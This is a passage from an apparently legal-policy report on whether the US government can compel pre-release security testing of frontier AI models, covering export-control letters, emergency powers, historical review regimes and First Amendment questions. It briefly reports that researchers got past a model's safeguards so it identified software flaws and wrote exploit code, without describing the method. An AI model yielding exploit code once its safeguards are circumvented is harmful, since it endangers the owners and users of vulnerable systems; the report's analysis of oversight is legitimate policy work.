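Title I of the act lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. An agency might try to order early use of a model as a service, which would give the government priority but would not by itself keep the model from other customers. To control what reaches the civilian market, the president would have to find that the material is "scarce and critical", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That finding would be difficult to make for software, which costs almost nothing to copy, though the chips that run it may be scarce.

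Congress may narrow Title I. H.R. 7688, which the House Financial Services Committee approved 41 to 0 in April, would allow the title's use only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The bill would also extend the act for five years. It had no Senate companion in August, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The act is in force in early December 2026 only through a temporary extension, because most of its powers were due to expire on September 30. The stopgap funding bill text posted by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) includes an extension of the act, and the president signed the stopgap on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). On October 8, the administration announced plans to spend up to $150 million under the act on oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's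 *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). The stopgap's funding and several neighboring extensions end on December 11, so the act probably needs another renewal by then. A lapse would affect information gathering less than contracts, because section 705 provides that its own powers continue for two years after the act ends.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

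On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company by letter that it would need a license before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

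The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the letter. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters (2026). The immediate cause was a report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious that was. The administration says Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered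 export controls on latest AI models*). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called the controls a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account. The technique got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including some much weaker ones, could write the same code. Neither side has published the Amazon report, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute.

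Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps. On June 26 he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to its own foreign employees, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he lifted the license requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had built a new filter that, by the company's own measurement, blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

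### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS notify a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a hostile country's military intelligence service. These notices, called "is informed" letters, take effect at once and are usually secret. Commerce has used them fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that a ban covering every foreigner in the world was new.

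The government's position is strongest on model weights. Sending weights abroad transfers the technology itself, and the "deemed export" rule treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States the same way. But an ordinary customer never receives the weights, only answers from a model running on the company's computers.

BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that this kind of remote use was a service outside its control. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent the letter. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use. The bill would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

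Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, that a foreign laboratory could train its own model on the answers it receives, so access may eventually give away much of the technology. The essay finds little support for this argument in the rules on ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations don't treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

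Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, sees another possible basis in the regulations' definition of technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. A model's instructions for building a cyberweapon might qualify. That would support controlling dangerous answers, but to ban all foreign use, the government would need proof that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers.

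The procedure was also open to challenge. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later testified that Commerce's letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

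No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers, but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Congress also exempted decisions under the 2018 act from most of the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies, so a future plaintiff would probably have to show that Commerce had plainly gone beyond the statute or violated the Constitution. Few companies could afford to keep a product off the market during such a case, so even a letter with a doubtful legal basis can get them to comply.

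### Export controls as pressure for testing

The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter was not a response to a refused test, and the license requirement that Bloomberg quotes contained no demand for another test.

Testing still became part of the settlement. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's June 30 letter listed Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The same day, Anthropic publicly promised government testers "expanded early access" to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. It also promised staff to work alongside the testers and computing power for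 their research. Anthropic had cooperated with government testers for nearly two years, so it might have offered some of this anyway. But it made the promises at the end of 18 days under controls that the government could reimpose.

OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first because the government asked it to, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). It decided this while Anthropic's Fable 5 was still unavailable.

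The best evidence that the administration sees export controls as backing for its voluntary tests is an answer Kessler gave in July. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler did not claim a power to order a test, but said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in Executive Order 14409.

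BIS could also grant a license only if the company first let the NSA examine the model. This would affect domestic sales only indirectly, because a company could sell the model within the United States without a license if it could verify customers' nationality and keep its foreign staff away from the model. But most developers want to sell worldwide and employ many foreign researchers, so they would probably accept the test.

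The approach would work worst on open-weight models. Export regulations generally exclude published software, so a developer might escape the controls by releasing the weights before BIS acted.

### Emergency powers and government purchases

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block or regulate transactions involving foreign interests. Treasury has used it to stop Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia, so it may cover remote use of a model better than export controls do. But it does not cover a sale between an American developer and an American customer in which no foreigner has an interest. It also exempts the exchange of "informational materials", and a developer could argue that a model's answers qualify. Lutnick did not cite the act in June, and the Harvard Law Review essay describes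 it as an even weaker legal basis than export controls.

The government has much stronger legal authority as a customer. An agency can refuse to buy a model it has not tested, and it could require a supplier to submit each new model for testing before public release. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Justice Department lawyers argued that AI models were too "enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate like hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That would be a good reason to insist on thorough tests before buying.

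A company that dislikes the terms can decline to sell, as Anthropic did when it refused to relax its limits on military use. In response, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. The ban on contractors could have cut Anthropic off from Amazon, a Pentagon contractor that supplies much of its computing power.

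In August a federal judge ruled against the government. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the record justifying the measures as "slim". A separate case over another supply-chain rule was still pending in Washington. Agencies can still set conditions for their own purchases, but the ruling makes it riskier for them to punish a company that rejects those conditions by targeting its other business.

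### The major questions doctrine

If the government stopped relying on pressure and used one of these laws to order every frontier developer to submit its models, it would probably face the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, courts require clear authorization from Congress before the executive branch can exercise a power of great economic and political weight. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used it to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing power companies away from coal under a rarely used section of the Clean Air Act. The justices were suspicious partly because the agency had claimed a sweeping new power under an old law and Congress had repeatedly declined to create a similar program.

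A testing mandate built on export controls would raise both suspicions. Commerce had never treated access to an AI model as an export before June, and Congress has considered testing bills for more than a year without passing one. A judge could reasonably conclude that lawmakers do not think the power exists yet. Using the word "property" in section 705 to create an industry-wide testing system would face the same objection.

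The 2024 reporting demand is much easier to defend. Section 705 explicitly mentions reports, only a handful of companies had to file them, and writing up tests a company has already done costs little compared with training a model.

Government lawyers would reply that the major questions doctrine has less force in national security, where Congress often gives presidents broad powers on purpose. The Supreme Court has not settled whether that is right. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, six justices held that the emergency powers act did not let Trump impose tariffs. Only three of the six relied on the doctrine, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, one of the three dissenters, argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. A temporary letter to one company about Chinese spies would therefore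 be more likely to survive a legal challenge than a permanent rule for every developer.

Even the president's power to regulate through federal purchasing has limits. The Biden administration required federal contractors to have their workers vaccinated against Covid-19, and in 2022 a federal appeals court in Atlanta held that this probably exceeded the president's authority over procurement. Requiring a supplier to submit for testing the model it is selling to the government would be much closer to an ordinary purchase term, but extending that requirement to every model it makes, including those the government has no plan to buy, would look more like the vaccine rule.

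## When has the United States compelled security review of private technology before?

Since the Second World War, Congress has required security review of private nuclear technology, patent applications and imaging satellites. Congress can therefore make a company submit a commercial product to security officials, and can ban the product until they license it. The NSA sought similar control over cryptography in the late 1970s but had to settle for a voluntary review of research papers. The government has repeatedly lost control when the sensitive part was information that other people could copy or work out themselves.

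### Nuclear information and private reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats information and equipment differently. It restricts information based on its subject. Restricted Data, such as a weapon design, is secret from its creation, which lawyers call being "born secret" or "born classified". Goodale (1979), in *‘Born Classified’*, explained that the government has to show only that the information meets the definition of Restricted Data and that the person publishing it had the knowledge the act requires. The government does not have to show that anyone classified the information or leaked it.

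Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone who discloses Restricted Data with reason to believe that doing so will injure the United States or help a foreign nation commits a crime, and a judge can forbid the disclosure in advance. The act provides compensation for some nuclear patents that the government revokes or takes over, but it pays nothing to a person who is only required to keep information secret.

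Officials have rarely applied the doctrine to commercial technology. The best-known case is SILEX, an Australian company's method of enriching uranium with lasers. The Energy Department classified it in 2001, and the company later licensed it to General Electric. Private companies can thus still do business with a classified technology, at least when its few possible customers can all get security clearances.

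The doctrine's main test in court came in 1979. The managing editor of The Progressive, a political magazine, asked the Energy Department to check the accuracy of an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Two days later the department's general counsel asked the magazine not to publish it. Officials offered to help rewrite the secret passages, but the editors refused, and on March 9 Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication.

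The editors said that Morland's facts were already public, but in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979), Warren found that the article contained concepts vital to the hydrogen bomb that he could not find in public sources. He doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb requires a large and sophisticated industry, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country develop one faster. He reasoned that if he wrongly silenced the magazine, the error could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war. He offered the two sides mediation by a panel of five, and when they did not agree to it, he issued a preliminary injunction on March 26.

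Warren's comparison would justify restricting almost any technology that might kill a great many people, so the argument depends heavily on how much a given disclosure adds to the danger. The editors disputed that added danger when they asked him to lift the injunction. They argued that newly published articles had made it ineffective because the three key concepts were in the public domain, according to a later opinion of the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin.

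The government abandoned the case after other newspapers published the information, and the magazine ran the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The trial judge had been willing to stop publication in an extreme case, but his order lasted only six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. No appeals court decided whether the government could constitutionally apply the born-secret doctrine to a private writer.

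Under the act, a company needs a license to build or run a nuclear power plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which succeeded the Atomic Energy Commission as regulator, can refuse a license, attach conditions, inspect the plant and order it to shut down. Before granting a license, it must find that doing so would not harm the country's defense and security. An applicant can ask for a hearing and then go to federal court, but gets no compensation for a refusal.

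Commercial nuclear reactors have needed federal approval for seven decades, and more than 90 now operate under such licenses. The reviews are slow. In May 2025 Trump tried to speed them up by ordering the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months, but that is still about 26 times as long as the 21 days in Warner's bill. A utility can tolerate that wait for a plant that will run for 60 years, but an AI developer's model would probably be obsolete before the review ended.

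### Secret patents

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, an inventor starts a security review by applying for a patent. The Patent and Trademark Office screens applications for sensitive subjects and lets the Defense Department, the Energy Department and other designated agencies inspect those that look risky. If the head of one of these agencies concludes that publication would be "detrimental to national security", the commissioner for patents must issue a secrecy order, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

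A secrecy order prevents the patent office from granting a patent and restricts what the inventor can disclose. It can apply to an invention that a private person developed and owns without government help, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. The mildest orders forbid exports but allow other disclosures for legitimate business. The strictest treat the application as classified and require secure storage. An inventor who violates an order can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years.

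Each order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it indefinitely. The inventor can ask the agency to lift or loosen the order and can appeal to the commerce secretary. Both remedies are inside the executive branch, so they are a weak safeguard against an overcautious agency.

The law also requires an inventor who wants to patent an American invention abroad to get a license or wait six months after applying at home. The wait gives defense agencies a chance to examine the invention before it leaves the country, much as Warner's 21 days would let the NSA examine a model before it goes on sale.

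At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to patent office figures reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. *Your patent sucks*, a patent-law video, gives a more recent total of 6,543. From fiscal 2020 to 2024, agencies imposed 674 new orders and lifted 81. Orders accumulate because officials risk very little by renewing one for another year but may be blamed for a disaster if they lift it too early.

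Secrecy orders mostly affect inventors who worked with government support, as the Federation of American Scientists (2016) noted. Of the 674 new orders, 76, or about 11 percent, were "John Doe" orders on private inventors. The number of John Doe orders varied from year to year, with 29 in fiscal 2021, one in 2022, and none in 2024.

Very few patent applications end in secrecy orders. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) puts the number at about 50 of the 600,000 applications filed each year. That is consistent with the 45 new orders in fiscal 2020 but not the 356 in fiscal 2024, though even 356 is only about one application in 1,700. A former patent commissioner quoted by IPWatchdog says the work occupies a few dozen of the office's roughly 10,000 employees.

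The patent office can screen applications with little effort because applicants must describe their inventions in full. An official who reads about a new missile guidance system knows at once that the Air Force should see it. A developer's description of an AI model would be much less useful, because even the developer may not know what the model can do until someone tests it.

Inventors can claim compensation for the damage a secrecy order causes and for the government's use of the invention. They apply first to the agency that asked for secrecy. If the two sides can't agree, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for more. In May 2014, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued over an Air Force order, and they settled for $63,000 in December 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Few such payments are on the public record.

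Claimants must prove what secrecy cost them, but they have no sales figures because the order kept them from selling the invention. An AI company whose release the government delayed for three weeks would be in a better position, because it could estimate its losses from its sales after the release.

### Cryptography in the 1970s

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious research in cryptography, the science of codes. Then academic researchers, including Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University, found ways for strangers to exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. This was useful to banks and businesses but threatened the NSA's ability to break codes. No law required the researchers to show the agency their papers.

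In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, to warn that publishing cryptography research might violate arms export rules. The agency said Meyer had acted on his own. The letter still led Hellman to present two students' papers himself at a conference that autumn, because Stanford's lawyers thought a professor could bear the legal risk better than the students could.

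The next year the NSA used the Invention Secrecy Act to obtain secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and on a cheap voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle. The inventors protested publicly, and the government lifted both orders within months. The agency has made little visible use of the act lately, sponsoring two new orders in fiscal 2024 and none in the four years before.

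Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then looked for a compromise. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a study group, which in 1981 recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask an author to change a paper or hold it back, and an advisory committee could give a second opinion. Because authors could refuse, there was no need to compensate them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, opposing even voluntary review.

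Some researchers cooperated with the voluntary reviews, but strong cryptography still reached the public. The government used export controls to hold back commercial products for longer, but dropped most of them around 2000 after industry pressure and court rulings that treated computer code as speech. The voluntary system probably prevented a damaging fight with the universities, but it could keep a secret only if nearly every capable researcher took part, including those abroad.

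### The NSA's request of 2026

AI companies have now put the NSA in a similar position. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies said that they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the findings, and that they would not publish their methods. They did not announce a pause in the research.

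The New York Times had reported two days earlier that the NSA had asked for a pause in cryptography research. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency wanted the companies to leave further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, confirmed the request but found it unclear whether all the companies had complied. On December 7, Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cited two unnamed people who said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused. One of them said Anthropic had paused in October. The pauses therefore probably happened, though no company has confirmed one.

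According to Reuters' sources, the NSA is also considering rules that might require government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit what commercial customers can do with models in this field, and require a first look at significant findings. If the government made the first look binding, it would amount to the 1981 review without the author's right to refuse. One source said some foreign cryptographers feared losing access to their own work, as a private physicist can under the born-secret doctrine. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA meant these as formal requirements or who would enforce them.

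Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thinks restricting the research is bound to fail because foreign companies will do it too: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Industry and independent experts also argue that the restrictions would damage national security (Geller, 2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*).

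Delay has some value even if Soghoian is right. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to move their systems to safer cryptography in the first half of 2027, and every month of secrecy before then protects systems that nobody has yet upgraded. But this benefit is temporary. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates apply to cryptography, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. A short delay tied to repair work is therefore much easier to defend than an open-ended one.

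VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He does not name the models, give a legal basis, or say how the companies responded. If he is right, some developers already face something close to an approval requirement with no published rule or appeal, unlike the cryptographers of 1981, who knew the terms of their arrangement and could refuse.

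### Licenses for imaging satellites

The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 requires a company under US jurisdiction to get a license from the Commerce Department before operating a private imaging satellite. The company deals with a single civilian office, Commerce's National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which handles applications. Commerce must consult the Defense Department, and the defense secretary determines which conditions national security requires. The secretary of state has a similar role on foreign policy, and intelligence officials advise.

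Since 2020, Commerce has sorted satellite systems into three tiers according to what else is on the market:

1. If foreign companies already sell similar images, the system gets only the basic conditions that the law requires.
2. If only American companies sell similar images, the government can also order temporary limits on what the system photographs or distributes.
3. If nobody sells similar images, Commerce can add further conditions, normally for no more than three years.

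Commerce is supposed to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete application. In 2023 it removed 39 temporary conditions on systems in the third tier. The rules therefore loosen as the technology becomes common, which often doesn't happen with patent secrecy orders.

The Commerce Department can fine a company that violates its license and can suspend the license. The company can ask for a hearing and then go to court, but the law provides no compensation for images it was not allowed to sell.

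The power to order temporary limits, often called shutter control, is the strongest in the system, but officials have preferred other methods. When the United States went to war in Afghanistan in 2001, the government paid roughly $2 million a month for exclusive rights to the best commercial images of the country. American companies have withheld commercial images of the Persian Gulf war since April 2026 at the government's request, according to Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*. One of them, Planet Labs, resumed its supply of Middle East images in July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), but companies were restricting coverage again by the start of December.

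The government has a serious reason to want satellite images of the Middle East restricted, since officials and members of Congress fear that Iran uses them to target American bases, according to a Russian-language report, NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). Critics say the motive is to hide the impact of American strikes. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarizes New York Times material on the Trump administration's pressure on the companies. In *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), the researcher Ollie Ballinger says the companies cooperate because the government is their biggest customer.

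The restrictions did not keep the damage to American bases secret, because other countries' satellites could still see it. According to Kelevitch, the Washington Post documented hits on at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites. Its reporters used 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against pictures from a European civil satellite program. The restrictions may still have denied Iran sharper or more frequent images.

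### What carries over to AI models

The table compares the features that made review easier or harder in each field with the position of frontier models.

| Technology | What starts the review | Who owns it | What officials can physically control | How easily it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons information | Creation of the information | Anyone who works it out | Bomb materials, but not the information | Very easily after publication |
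| Private reactors | A plan to build or run one | A small number of companies | The plant and its fuel | Hardly at all |
| Patent applications | Filing | Applicants of every kind, with about 600,000 applications a year | Usually nothing | Easily after publication |
| Cryptography | An author's decision to submit a paper | Researchers worldwide, and lately a few AI companies | Nothing | Very easily after publication |
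| Imaging satellites | A plan to operate one | A small number of companies | The satellite and ground stations | Slowly, though foreign rivals sell similar images |
| Frontier models | Commercial release, under Warner's bill | A handful of leading developers | The chips and data centers, but not published weights | Very easily once someone publishes or steals the weights |

Frontier AI most resembles the earlier cases in having few owners. In 1978 the NSA had to worry about any mathematician who could write a paper on cryptography, whereas in 2026 it could reach the leading AI laboratories by contacting three companies. A law that applied to a dozen developers would be far easier to administer than the Invention Secrecy Act. But developers of open-weight models are only months behind the leading laboratories, so the number of developers that matter will keep growing.

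The clear trigger used in earlier reviews carries over to AI only in part. A model's release is as definite an event as a satellite launch, but the law would have to decide which releases count, a problem that reactors do not pose. The patent system also has an advantage that AI law lacks, because inventors come to the government for a patent, while a developer needs nothing from the government to release a model. Even so, inventors who prefer to keep an invention as a trade secret can avoid most of the review by never applying.

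Physical control works less well for AI models than for nuclear reactors or satellites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can seal a reactor, and a satellite operator cannot hide a rocket launch. Officials could detect training by watching the data centers where companies train large models, but this would not reveal what the finished model could do.

An AI model is easy to copy, which makes it more like Morland's article than a power plant. Early review is therefore more valuable, because nobody can recall the weights after release. Long secrecy, however, is nearly pointless when a competitor may build a similar model within months. The precedents therefore support a short, compulsory examination before release much better than an indefinite ban.

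Satellite licensing is the best precedent for a statute, even though a satellite, unlike an AI model, is hard to copy. Congress could borrow the licensing system's single civilian office, deadline and right of appeal, and let the NSA and the Energy Department set the security tests. The system's tiers are also worth adapting. A model no more capable than those available from foreign companies could get a light review, which would leave testers more time for models with new capabilities.

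An AI law should also prevent the kind of informal pressure that satellite companies faced in 2026. The government had a legal procedure for restricting images, with written orders that a company could challenge, but still relied on requests that its suppliers were afraid to refuse. Congress could require any government request to delay or withdraw a model to go through the statutory procedure, in writing, with a copy to the intelligence committees. Otherwise, a testing law might add a second set of demands while leaving the informal pressure in place.

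## Would a testing requirement survive a constitutional challenge?

A law requiring companies to give the government access to a model before its release would probably survive, if Congress let companies contest a demand before fines began and limited what officials could do with the weights. A law requiring government approval before release is at greater risk, because officials could stop a release based on findings that the company may not be allowed to read. Both predictions are uncertain because no American court is known to have ruled on a law making developers submit models for government testing. The closest decisions concern encryption programs, hotels, pesticides and wind farms.

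Congress has broad power to regulate the sale of software, so a company challenging the requirement would rely mainly on the Bill of Rights. The First Amendment protects speech, the Fourth bars unreasonable searches, and the Fifth requires fair procedure and payment for property the government takes.

### Whether weights and answers are speech

The answer determines how much the government must prove. Judges uphold an ordinary business regulation if it has a rational basis. If a law restricts speech because of its content, the government must normally satisfy strict scrutiny by showing that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive law would do so. A law that restricts speech for reasons unrelated to its message usually gets intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a reasonably close fit between the law and that interest.

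The leading cases come from the fight over encryption exports. As a doctoral student, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a license to publish it. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three judges on a Ninth Circuit appeals panel held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was protected expression. They reasoned that cryptographers used it much as mathematicians use equations. Judge T.G. Nelson dissented, writing that most people want encryption code for what it does and have no interest in discussing it. The court later withdrew the opinion, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, so it may persuade other judges but does not bind them.

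Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that courts should consider what the code does when deciding how far the government may regulate it. The court wrote that national security can outweigh the interest in speech if the government shows that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule will directly reduce them. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid, because they had changed.

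Model weights are more like object code, the machine-readable form of a program, than source code, because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They read *Bernstein* as excluding object code, although the panel left that question open. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York treated both forms of code as potential speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

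A developer's best argument that model weights are speech is that researchers study them to learn how models work, so publishing them communicates something. This argument is much stronger for a developer of open-weight models than for a company that sells access and keeps its weights private. No court is known to have decided whether weights are speech.

Whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers is more disputed. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Bartholdi 2026) argues that it does, because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source and because developers make editorial choices when they select training data and design safeguards. The second reason relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision about how social media companies choose what to show. The Columbia Journalism Review describes opponents who argue that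 speech requires a speaker who knows what he is saying when he says it, and a developer does not know what its model will tell a given customer.

The first court to face the question did not settle it. A mother sued Character Technologies after her teenage son, who had used one of its chatbots, killed himself. In 2025 a federal judge in Orlando was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. FIRE, a free speech group, urged an immediate appeal, but the case settled without a definitive answer, according to Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*

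A company challenging a testing law would want strict scrutiny, and could argue that officials judge a model by the content of its answers, such as whether it explains how to make a nerve agent. But the Supreme Court has upheld national-security laws under demanding review. In 2010 it allowed Congress to ban expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even when the advice consisted of speech. In January 2025 it unanimously upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The justices assumed that the law burdened speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and gave substantial weight to the government's predictions about security. Those decisions would help the government defend a short period of testing even if a judge treated both a model's weights and its answers as speech.

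### Approval before release as a prior restraint

A prior restraint stops speech before it happens, and courts presume it is unconstitutional. The *Bernstein* panel objected less to export licenses themselves than to how officials granted them. Agencies had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. The only standard was whether an export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and rejected applicants could not go to court.

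The panel measured this system against *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. Under *Freedman*, a censor may hold back a work only for a brief, fixed period, and a court must review the decision quickly. The censor must bring the case to court and bear the burden of proof.

In September, the Senate negotiators left open whether officials would have to persuade a judge before blocking a model. If weights are speech, *Freedman* would largely settle that question, because the agency could delay the release briefly but would then have to sue. The government's best answer is a 2002 Supreme Court decision about permits for events in Chicago's parks. The justices held that a permit system that ignores the content of speech does not need all of *Freedman*'s safeguards, as long as officials follow clear standards and applicants can go to court.

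Mark and Scher expect courts to allow approval rules as an "administrative prior restraint". That is reasonable for a law with deadlines, published criteria and judicial review, but too optimistic for one that lets an agency refuse any model it considers contrary to national security, which is the kind of discretion the court faulted in *Bernstein*. An order against a particular publication would face a stricter test, as in the *Progressive* case. Mark and Scher say the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

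An access requirement avoids most First Amendment objections, because officials cannot refuse permission to release a model. A developer could still object that the 21-day wait in Warner's S. 5061 restricts its speech, but a judge would probably weigh that modest delay against the danger of releasing weights that cannot be recalled. S. 2938 is more vulnerable to a challenge, because it sets no deadline for the tests and might therefore let the energy secretary delay a release indefinitely.

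The same reasoning may protect other safety laws. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that courts should have upheld SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, if it had become law. The bill would have required developers either to certify that they had reasonably excluded certain extremely hazardous abilities or to take precautions against the use of those abilities.

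Officials can violate the First Amendment by using even a valid law to punish a critic. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the Pentagon had done so by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The judge wrote that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". By the end of the case, officials' only concern specific to Anthropic was that they could not "trust" it, and they cited its hostility in the press. Days before the designation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

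An approval requirement would give officials more opportunities to retaliate in this way, because they could attribute a refusal to secret test results. Under an access requirement, they could still harass a company with demands, but they could not permanently keep its model off the market.

### Forced disclosure as compelled speech

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. A developer could argue that handing over weights, or explaining its own test results, is compelled speech. The best recent guide is the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), which concerned an Oregon law that required drug companies to report certain price increases, and the reasons for them, to a state agency. The court treated the reports as commercial speech and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny.

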